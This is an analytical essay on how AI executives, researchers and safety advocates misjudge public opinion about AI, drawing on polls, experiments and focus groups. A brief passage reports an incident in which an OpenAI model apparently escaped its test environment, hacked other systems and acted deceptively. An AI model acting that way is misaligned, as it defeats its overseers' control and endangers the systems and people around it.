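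People can project their views onto others even when they know their views are unusual. Fornaro (2025), in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, asked 1,536 American adults in February 2023 to place the country's opinion on abortion, and then their own, on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose access) to +3 (strongly support it). When the reason for an abortion was that the woman was unmarried, their own answers averaged 0.11 and their guesses about the country averaged −0.07, so they thought the country leaned slightly against access when it leaned slightly in favor.

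Respondents who called themselves pro-life misjudged opinion most. They knew that their views were more extreme than the average American's, as did those who called themselves pro-choice, but they underestimated the difference. An engineer who admits to being more enthusiastic about AI than most people could make the same mistake.

A link between people's own views and their guesses about what others think doesn't prove that they are projecting, because some people adopt opinions they believe are popular.

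### Politicians and the people who contact them

Politicians can lose their jobs by misreading voters, so they have good reason to judge public opinion accurately. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) tested how well American state legislators and candidates did this in 2012 and 2014. In 3,765 responses, politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on nine issues. The study compared the 2014 estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans.

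On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were. They guessed that 49.6% supported same-sex marriage, when 56.6% did. They underestimated support for background checks on gun purchases by about 36 points. In 2012, they guessed that almost 32% of their constituents wanted to abolish all federal welfare programs, though an earlier poll had found that about 9% did.

The politicians knew something about their districts, since those in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. But nearly all the estimates were too conservative, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out when many politicians make them.

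Republican politicians overestimated support for the conservative position by more than ten points on every issue, which is consistent with projection. But Democratic politicians made smaller errors in the same direction on all issues but one, whereas projection would have led them to overestimate support for the liberal position. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians in both parties heard too much from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in Congress, and they were especially likely to contact Republican politicians. This evidence is correlational, and Broockman and Skovron acknowledge that the bias could shrink or reverse if liberals became more vocal.

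### Underestimating support for action on climate change

Mildenberger and Tingley's *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019) used six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China. In every group, people's guesses about what others thought leaned toward their own opinions. Overall, they also underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. In an experiment, people became more supportive of climate policy after revising their beliefs about what others thought. Misjudging public opinion can therefore reduce support for a policy that most people want, if those who think they are in a minority lose interest in it.

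Researchers in Norway studied opinion on a narrower proposal, that canteens have one meat-free day a week to reduce emissions. They surveyed 1,739 citizens, 794 local politicians and 1,192 civil servants. Some respondents gave their own opinion, and others said whether they thought a majority of Norwegians supported the idea. All three groups underestimated support. Politicians and civil servants were more likely than citizens to think that supporters were in the minority, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in background and ideology. Because each person answered only one of the two questions, respondents couldn't make their answers match, but the researchers also couldn't check whether individuals projected their own views onto others.

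### When stereotypes outweigh projection

People tend to project their views onto groups they consider similar to themselves and to rely on stereotypes of groups they consider different. American foreign-policy elites show the second tendency. Between 2004 and 2024, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 4,852 of them, including officials, academics and journalists, alongside 13,687 members of the public. The elites estimated public support for 24 positions, such as sending weapons to Ukraine or reducing the US commitment to NATO.

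On average, 80% of the elites underestimated public support for policies that involved the country more in world affairs, and 93% overestimated support for policies that involved it less. Supporters and opponents of a policy tended to err in the same direction, so projecting their own views onto the public can't have been the main cause. Most of the elites seem to have thought the public was isolationist. Their estimates had almost no relationship to actual support (a correlation of 0.06), whereas studies of domestic issues have found correlations between 0.58 and 0.97.

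These errors might occur only because percentages are hard to estimate. A 2018 experiment tested this by asking elites and the public about a hypothetical military intervention in Africa. When respondents read that NATO supported the intervention rather than opposed it, public support rose by 19 points, but the elites' estimates of public support rose by only 4. Members of the public also underestimated support, but the elites' estimates were about 15 points lower than theirs, so knowing a subject well evidently doesn't guarantee knowing what the public thinks about it. Elites who thought the public was especially isolationist made the largest errors.

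### What technology entrepreneurs would project

Projection causes little error when people's views are typical, but technology entrepreneurs hold an unusual mix of political views. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports surveys of nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, more than 1,100 political donors and a sample of the public. Most of the entrepreneurs were millionaires, and their companies had raised more than $19.6 billion in total.

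The technology entrepreneurs studied by Broockman and colleagues were typically at least as liberal as Democratic voters on redistribution, social issues and globalization, but they resembled Republican donors on government regulation. This mix was rare in every other group the researchers examined. An entrepreneur who assumed most Americans shared these views would tend to overestimate support for free trade and underestimate support for regulating business. The second error would matter for AI, since a large majority of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies.

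Colleagues might not correct technology workers who misjudge public opinion. At Stanford University, computer science students already held many of the same views as technology founders, while biology students did not. New recruits may therefore already share their employers' views, which would make opinions that are unusual among the public seem normal.

The researchers didn't ask entrepreneurs to guess what the public thought, so the study can't show that entrepreneurs assume the public shares their views. It also covered technology founders in general, not AI researchers or safety advocates. The survey dates from February 2017, according to *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, an account by one of the researchers, and the industry's politics may have changed since.

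### Conflicting predictions for AI insiders

These studies suggest several ways AI insiders might misjudge the public. The table applies them to an executive who is enthusiastic about AI and a safety advocate who is very worried about it.

| If insiders… | The executive would… | The safety advocate would… |
|---|---|---|
| Project their own views | Underestimate concern | Overestimate concern |
| Judge by the people they hear from | Underestimate concern, if these are mostly satisfied customers | Overestimate concern, if these are mostly other worried people |
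| Err as people do about climate policy | Underestimate support for regulation | Underestimate support for regulation |
| Have a stereotype of a fearful public | Overestimate concern | Overestimate concern |
| Have a stereotype of an indifferent public | Underestimate concern | Underestimate concern |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A safety advocate might project personal fears onto the public while assuming that ordinary people don't care about regulation. An executive who reads angry posts all day could overestimate public concern without holding any stereotype of the public.

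Insiders may project their own views onto the public when they think it is similar to them, and rely on stereotypes when they think it is different. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that AI researchers tend to assume people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, a view known as the deficit model. Researchers who hold this view probably consider the public different from themselves, which would make them more likely to stereotype it. But this is an inference from research on other subjects, and it doesn't show how large their errors would be.

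### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing polls on AI with estimates of current public opinion from AI executives, researchers, safety advocates or legislators. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local policymakers about their own expectations and policy preferences. Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used a survey of 129 state legislators to study how AI policy becomes partisan.

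Surveys of AI researchers have come close to measuring whether they misjudge public opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether members of the public "worry too much about the risks of AI", and those at companies were more likely to agree than others. But agreeing is a judgment about how much people *should* worry, and a researcher could agree while greatly underestimating how many people are worried.

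*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to predict how widely the public would come to accept that digital minds (computers with experiences of their own) exist, and to guess what their peers would predict. AI research and policy experts guessed, on average, that their peers' median answer would be 53.9%. The actual median was 57.5%, and the underestimate of 3.6 points was small enough to be due to chance. These experts judged one another fairly well, but this is little evidence of whether they could judge the public.

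The closest thing to a direct test is the forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. They were mostly early-career AI professionals, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. One question was what share of Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

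Epoch AI compares this to economists' complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their own technology. Some respondents who predicted more than 5% expected job losses and safety concerns to attract much more attention than they did. But the error was only about 1.4 percentage points. Many respondents probably picked a round number, and when the true figure is close to zero, a guess has far more room to be too high than too low. Respondents also had to predict how much Americans would care about AI in the future, so someone who knew exactly how much Americans cared at the time could still have been wrong.

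A proper test would be inexpensive. Before Pew's next survey, researchers could ask several hundred insiders to answer one of its questions and to estimate the share of Americans who will give each answer. Ordinary Americans would need to guess too, because otherwise an error that everyone makes could be mistaken for one specific to the AI industry. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, for instance, Americans on average overestimated how many others thought extinction by AI was likely.

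No one has run such a test yet, so there are only anecdotes. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces podcasts about AI risk, interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew. The host, Rob Wiblin, said that he and almost everyone he talked to about AI were "completely out of touch" with how the public felt.

Wiblin was most surprised by people's reasons for worrying about AI. Among the 57% of Americans who told Pew that AI posed a high risk to society, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% inaccurate information, 17% loss of control over AI, 11% misuse and 9% job loss. Wiblin shared the first concern but would not have ranked it highest, and thought few people in the industry would.

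Insiders may also understand a poll question differently from other people. Pew found that 66% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Wiblin, who found this striking, was thinking of the algorithms in dating apps. Yam pointed out that the question didn't mention apps, and said other people might have imagined something more like a robot predicting their preferences.

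The interview is weak evidence of misreading, because Wiblin gave no guesses before seeing the results and surprise is hard to measure afterward. Many of the gaps he and Yam discussed were differences between experts' own opinions and the public's, which an insider could already have known about. But one remark sounds like projection. Wiblin was somewhat surprised that the public was fairly comfortable with AI helping to identify criminal suspects, because he himself worried that governments would use AI for mass surveillance.

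## The claim that the public is ill-informed or has been frightened

People in the AI industry often say that the public dislikes AI because "doomers", people who predict that AI will end in disaster, have frightened everyone, or because the public hasn't understood what AI can do. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, combined the two explanations when he warned that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation" (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI*, 2025).

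Both claims are about why people are concerned about AI. A poll can show that half of Americans are mainly concerned without showing the cause, so the best tests are experiments, trends over time and comparisons between people who know more and less about AI.

### Huang and Lehane on "doomers"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the best-known complaint about doomers on a podcast in January 2026. TechSpot reports that Huang said "very well-respected people" had done damage with an end-of-the-world narrative. He said 90% of the messaging was pessimistic and was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

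Huang explained his reasoning in the transcript of No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026). He said that people had talked two years earlier of slowing the industry down, but companies invested instead, and their models became better at reasoning and less prone to making things up. He considered this progress on safety because, in his view, a safe product must first work as advertised. Huang also recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had advised people not to become radiologists because AI would replace them. AI spread through radiology, but the number of radiologists rose, which Huang attributed to hospitals treating more patients once they could study scans faster.

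In May, Huang added that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but that their predictions could scare graduates away from software engineering just when the country needs more engineers (Fortune (2026)).

On the podcast, Huang worried mainly about investors and government officials rather than public opinion, and he suspected that some chief executives wanted regulation that would hold back competitors. Harrison Dupré writes in *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* that Huang called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful", but in the transcript those words follow a host's remark about extreme predictions, such as nobody being able to work again. Huang was complaining about the people who make such predictions, not the people who believe them. He also conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either side. Much of the investment in AI pays for Nvidia's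 chips, so the company would lose money if investors were scared off.

After a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, the authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction, according to *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said after the attack, in April 2026, that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the accused man's online posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalized him (NonZero Newsletter).

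That may be right about this attack, but one violent person is poor evidence of what millions of others think or why. Around the same time, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data center, and left a sign reading "no data centers". Besides blaming the doomers, Lehane criticized people who promise everyone a life of painting watercolors in a beach house, and said AI companies had to explain the benefits of AI much better.

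### Whether the timing and the worries fit

Concern about AI jumped in Pew's surveys between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT spread in the same year that warnings of extinction made the news, so the jump doesn't show whether the warnings frightened people. Earlier and later periods are more informative.

Many people were uneasy about AI before 2023. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 British study, asked people about eight common stories about AI. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt they had no control over AI's development, and some cited the power of corporations.

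Safety advocates' recent warnings can't explain public unease about AI that predates them, but films might. In a University of Texas study described in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, people who believed that entertainment media depict AI realistically were more likely to imagine apocalyptic robots or emotional partners than machines that take jobs or spy on people.

September 2026 was a harder test of whether the public has been frightened. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared two weeks later, and fear of extinction may well have grown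 by then.

But in that month's polls, the shares of people who expected AI to do more harm than good or thought it was developing too fast had barely changed since early 2026. Warnings might take longer than a few weeks to affect opinion, or might have little effect on people who already view AI negatively. Still, if warnings of extinction were the main cause of the public's dislike of AI, the loudest ones so far should have had a visible effect.

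People's specific worries don't closely match the warnings of extinction either. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) about 20 possible harms from AI. Of the respondents, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. More people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than AI "going rogue". *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), another American survey, found that concrete dangers such as scams and faked election media were among the top concerns.

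These results are evidence against the idea that safety advocates have determined which AI risks the public worries about most. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that the public has been frightened, since people may also fear job loss because of warnings, including those from AI executives.

### Experiments with frightening headlines

An experiment can separate the effect of warnings from the effects of other events. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias, and one about AI's benefits.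 The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the style would be the same for all three reading groups.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 out of 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not moving. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

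Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction from AI distracts people from its immediate harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Even after reading about extinction, people considered the immediate harms more likely than extinction.

The experiments show that warnings can make catastrophe seem more plausible, but only slightly. They don't show that warnings make people dislike AI. The second experiment included a question about feelings toward AI, but the main article doesn't report the results.

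The effect of warnings in ordinary life could be larger or smaller than the study measured. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, while the public has read such headlines for years. The effect might build up with repetition or fade within a day. Many people in the group that read nothing had probably also seen extinction headlines during 2023, which would make the measured difference too small. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in survey panel.

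*The guarded engagement loop* gives one reason to expect a larger effect. Bad news tends to influence people more than good news, and negative headlines attract more readers, so people may remember mostly the risks even if coverage is neutral on average. If so, the claim that the public has been frightened doesn't depend on Huang's figure of 90%. But the same mechanism would amplify reports of real scams, deepfakes and layoffs as well as doomers' warnings.

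A long argument may shift opinion more than a headline does. After the Harvard talk on extinction, attendees' average estimate of the risk rose by about six points. Kestin and Soares report that the share who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and that confidence grew most among people who had previously heard little about the subject. But the attendees had chosen to come, and few members of the public have heard an hour-long argument of this kind.

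### Warnings from the companies themselves

A common reply to Huang and Lehane is that AI companies did much of the frightening. Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, argues that executives created the problem by overhyping their products while alarming people about their economic future. Maney, who advises companies on marketing, thinks people can accept AI as a better search engine, but that companies ask them to accept too much at once by saying that AI agents should already be doing half their work or that they will soon be unemployed.

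Executives have issued such warnings. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Angelo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

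This reply doesn't refute the claim that warnings frightened the public. It only changes who is responsible if they did. Huang can easily accept that, since he has said he disagrees with "almost everything" Amodei says. Accepting it is more awkward for Lehane, whose own chief executive signed the extinction statement.

The motives behind the warnings are hard to judge. Angelo suggests that dramatic claims about AI and jobs may help justify the companies' valuations. But the leading companies work with models that the public won't see for weeks and have early data on later ones, so their staff may be reacting to progress that no one else can see (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*).

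Saying that doomers "frightened" the public also implies that the fear is unfounded. If the danger is real, people who became worried after hearing about it responded sensibly. Experiments on headlines can't show whether the danger is real.

### Suleyman's surprise and the deficit model

In November 2025, Suleyman wrote on X that it "cracks me up when I hear people call AI underwhelming". He said he had grown up playing Snake on a Nokia phone and found it "mindblowing" that people were unimpressed by software that could hold a fluent conversation and generate any image or video (PC Gamer).

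PC-Tablet's *Microsoft AI Head Finds Public AI Scepticism ‘Mindblowing’* explains that Suleyman's post followed a backlash against Microsoft's plan to build AI agents into Windows. Critics complained about unreliable features, privacy and the neglect of basic software problems. Suleyman was right that the technology had improved greatly, but someone can be amazed by a chatbot and still not want it in their operating system. He also did not claim that ignorance explains negative polls. Altman's February 2026 remark that progress felt "surprisingly slow" was about how quickly people were adopting AI, not whether they liked it.

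The stronger claim is that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. This is called the deficit model, and it implies that explaining the technology will win people over. Researchers who study science and society have criticized the model for decades, because people can have good reasons for distrust that are unrelated to technical knowledge.

After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, to take a well-known example, officials restricted sheep sales in the hills of Cumbria in northern England and told farmers to expect the restrictions to last three weeks. They lasted for years. The scientists had relied on data from clay soils, but radioactive caesium behaves differently in upland peat. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted the scientists partly because of such mistakes and because the scientists had ignored what farmers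 knew about their own land. Explaining radiation to the farmers would not have addressed either reason for their distrust.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that AI researchers tend to hold the deficit model, which attributes public concern to a lack of understanding. Researchers at companies are more likely than others to say the public worries too much. But O'Donovan and colleagues report that similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

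A researcher can believe that most people don't understand the risks without holding the deficit model. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, for example, might conclude that the public worries too little. When researchers named their biggest worry in their own words, 5.4% of the answers were about non-experts misunderstanding AI, and 3.4% were about existential risk. One respondent, who thought the public was too impressed by AI, complained that people fail to see that current AI "is not intelligent". Suleyman thought the opposite, that people weren't impressed enough.

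Researchers also wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means consulting people about how to use a system but not about whether to build it or what to research. This makes sense if the public mainly lacks knowledge, since early decisions are the most technical, but less so if people object to the goals of the research or to who controls it. Hardly any researchers raised the issue themselves. About four of the 3,718 answers (0.1%) gave a lack of public involvement as the biggest worry.

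### Whether knowledge lowers concern

Part of the deficit model's premise is true, because many people know little about how organizations use AI. In a British survey of 3,513 adults, 61% had heard of systems such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Communications of the ACM describes British focus groups on military AI in which inaccurate stories and misinformation from social media drove many of the participants' assumptions.

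If ignorance causes people to dislike AI, those who learn more about it should tend to like it more. Comparisons between users and non-users give this some support. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it. Among the same groups, 46% and 62% worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves.

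But people who like technology are also more likely to use it. The 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, but nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic itself thinks this probably explains their lower concern. Contrary to the deficit model, people with postgraduate degrees were almost ten points more worried about job loss than people with no more than a high school education. In Gallup's surveys, frequent users were more likely than others to expect to lose their own job.

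Experience can also reassure people too much. About a third of people who didn't worry about depending on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a fifth of those who did worry. The people who rely on AI most may have learned that relying on it does them no harm, or they may be slow to notice the harm.

Several studies suggest that knowing more about AI makes people more hopeful but not less afraid. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about AI had more positive attitudes but no fewer negative ones, and reports similar findings of its own. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), a small American study, people with low AI literacy were less hopeful than others but had similar fears about jobs and bias. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review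 of earlier research, found that people more familiar with AI usually approve of it more, but that AI literacy has mixed effects and can raise perceived risk. The surveys of experts show a similar pattern, since experts expect much larger benefits than the public does but share many of its worries.

Trends over time give less support to the deficit model. Gallup found that the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Negative views of AI also became more common in the last year of that period, and both increases appeared in every age group.

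Knowledge could still reduce worry, but the effect would be hard to see. Suppose becoming knowledgeable made a person 16 points less likely to be worried, which is the whole gap between daily users and non-users in Anthropic's survey. If six more people in every hundred became knowledgeable, worry would fall by only about one point (6% of 16). The growth in ChatGPT use from 18% to 44% of adults would lower it by about four points. Other causes could easily hide changes that small. But even on this generous estimate, a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the public's concern.

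Young adults are the hardest case for the deficit model to explain. They use chatbots more than any other age group, yet their concern has risen sharply since 2024. The national averages can't rule out that the increase came from young people who don't use AI, but young adults' expectations about work worsened too. In Gallup's survey, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Using chatbots for tasks such as writing essays may have taught some young adults what employers could use them for.

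Giving people information can make them more or less worried about AI, depending on what they are told. Americans and Germans who read that automation had not reduced overall employment became less worried about jobs, while the Harvard audience became more worried about extinction. Explaining AI to the public therefore won't necessarily persuade it to approve.

The public already rates AI's abilities fairly highly. When Anthropic asked about 14 workplace tasks, 75% of respondents said AI was at least as good as people at research, and 44% said the same of service and support, the lowest-rated task. People were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, so Suleyman's hope that better understanding would help has some basis. But nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work even for the tasks they thought it did best.

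### Distrust and doubts about who gains

The Associated Press quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagines a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Someone can have that fear without hearing a warning about extinction or misunderstanding AI, and most of the experts in Pew's survey also expected fewer jobs for truck drivers. On the podcast, Huang said there was a severe shortage of truck drivers because people don't want to spend their nights away from home. Even if that is true of the industry as a whole, it doesn't help a driver who wants to keep driving.

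People can remain distrustful even after they have been reassured about AI and have used it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The heaviest users trusted the companies more and were less inclined to slow AI down, but 74% of them wanted the government to play a role in AI, compared with 71% of the public. If support for regulation came mainly from unfamiliarity with AI, heavy users should have been less likely to support it.

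For some uses, people may care more about who operates an AI system than about how it works. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* concludes that patients give more weight to their clinician's ability to work with AI than to their own knowledge of it. A hospital could therefore gain more trust by training its doctors than by educating its patients. In the British survey, Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing. Roshni Modhvadia, who worked on the survey at the Ada Lovelace Institute, points out that such tools disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, so their concern may reflect experience.

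Many people also doubt that they will share in the gains. In an Economist/YouGov poll that Harrison Dupré cites, about 64% of Americans thought it unlikely that the general population would ever benefit economically from AI. A person can believe every claim about AI's future abilities and still expect the profits to go to someone else.

Lehane seems to have taken this objection seriously. In May 2026, a month after criticizing the doomers, he said that politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares its oil and gas revenue with residents (Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026)). OpenAI has an obvious interest in avoiding hostile politics, but sharing revenue would do little to calm people who fear extinction or educate people who don't understand AI. Lehane evidently thought, then, that part of the public's objection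 was about money.

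## Claims that the public shares, ignores or cannot grasp the fear of extinction

People who warn of extinction from AI and people who dislike those warnings disagree about whether the public has listened. Some safety advocates think the argument is too difficult for most people, while others think most people already agree with it. Critics call the fear of extinction a preoccupation of rich technologists, and some commentators think the public really objects to the technologists. Some evidence supports each of these descriptions, but it usually comes from one group of people or one survey question.

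### Whether ordinary people can follow the argument

The basic argument for existential risk is short. Companies are trying to build machines much smarter than people, and nobody knows how to make sure these machines do what people want, so they might permanently take control. Some members of the AI safety community have long doubted that outsiders can follow this argument. They speak of an "inferential gap", meaning that a listener would first have to learn many unfamiliar ideas.

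Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the claim that the public cannot grasp the risk. Critch was writing on LessWrong, a web forum used by many people in the AI safety community, in response to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022), which argued that people afraid of dangerous AI should at least consider trying to stop anyone from building it. Since about 2017, Critch had discussed the risk with Uber drivers, academics and strangers at social events, and found that they understood it easily. Critch summarized the whole argument as the claim that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble.

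Critch thinks underestimating outsiders has made the community plan more drastic actions than it should. A small group that believes nobody else can understand the danger may feel justified in acting alone, for example by using powerful AI to stop everyone else from building it.

Conversations like these can refute the claim that *nobody* outside the field follows the argument, since one driver who does is enough, but they can't show how many people follow it. Critch gives no count, chose whom to talk to and judged whether they had understood. A driver who hopes for a good rating also has a reason to appear to understand and agree. Following one sentence is also easier than answering the usual objections to it, such as that someone could switch the machine off.

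AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more systematic test, though its organizers call it small and scrappy. Across four polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power, then read one argument and estimated again. Their estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A split at least as uneven as this one, roughly 100 people to 75, would occur by chance about once in 14 tries.

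One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. They may have done so because they found it believable that AI will make a lot of music, rather than because they couldn't tell a good argument from an irrelevant one. Only two arguments did less to raise their estimates of the risk, so most respondents seem to have noticed that it gave them little reason to fear extinction.

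The argument that experts take the risk seriously raised people's estimates the least. It included 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a commenter suggested that this pulled people's answers toward 5%. If so, people understood the argument well, since someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate.

Counterarguments made a large difference. When AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Newcomers at the Harvard talk tended to raise their estimates despite hearing objections. Kestin and Soares report that one objection was that AI trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audiences were very different, but so was the format. Soares could answer each objection, while AI Impacts printed the objections last, with no reply.

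People can also understand the argument and reject it, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean confusion. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up a survey in which 26% of respondents disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. The researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the objections into recurring themes.

It is more defensible to doubt the public's grasp of AI policy. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that insiders know far more than everyone else, and he is wary of discussing existential risk with people who may lack the background to contribute productively. A person can know that a machine could be dangerous without knowing whether to restrict chip exports. But the same is true of nuclear power and interest rates, and voters can judge the goals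 of those policies while leaving much of the method to specialists.

### Whether the polls show agreement with the safety community

Other safety advocates think the public is already starting to agree with them. In spring 2026, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, wrote *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* on LessWrong. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue catch on like this one. About 90% of voters had the full conversation about AI, even when the volunteer said that people "could lose control over" it. The volunteer cites Quinnipiac's March poll as evidence that opinion had soured, and urges people who care about existential risk to talk to voters about it.

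One commenter doubted that the voters and the volunteer meant the same thing by "loss of control". Most complaints about AI, the commenter wrote, are about how companies, governments and employers use it, and voters use the phrase to mean that they have no personal control over any of these. The commenter thought most people would consider a machine taking over the world only when talking about a movie.

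The commenter compared safety advocates to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are concerned about "the UFO problem" and conclude that astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when the astronomers are concerned that people keep believing in them.

This claim is slightly overstated. Another commenter reported that ordinary people mainly asked whether AI would take their job and whether it would take over the world, though they took the first question more seriously. In Quinnipiac's September poll, a third of Americans worried more about AI acting on its own than about people misusing it, while about half worried more about misuse.

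The volunteer conceded much of the point. By "surprisingly open", the volunteer meant only that voters shared a general alarm. A year earlier, the volunteer would have expected them to call AI a bubble or a mere word predictor. The volunteer added that political allies need a common demand rather than a common belief. For example, UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can both want better telescopes.

Even general alarm may be less common than the canvassing suggests. The voters had stopped to read a campaign flyer before a Democratic primary, and the volunteer draws conclusions mainly about people with college degrees. The volunteer also judged which conversations had persuaded someone, and the post includes no check of those judgments against votes.

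Focus groups from the summer of 2026 show why support for safety rules is a poor measure of fear of extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The large majorities that favor safety standards in national polls therefore probably include many people who don't expect a catastrophe.

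The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

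Engagious says the incident had a sizable effect. That is plausible, but its summary includes no scores, and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the new version, for instance, it openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which somewhat supports the LessWrong commenter's remark about movies.

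The opposite mistake is to say that the public ignores the danger. The headline on Jain's poll says that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", but those voters only left AI out of their top two issues. Jain offers a better interpretation by comparing AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI is similar, people may treat the danger as theoretical until an event makes it feel real, as the Hugging Face story seems to have done in the focus groups.

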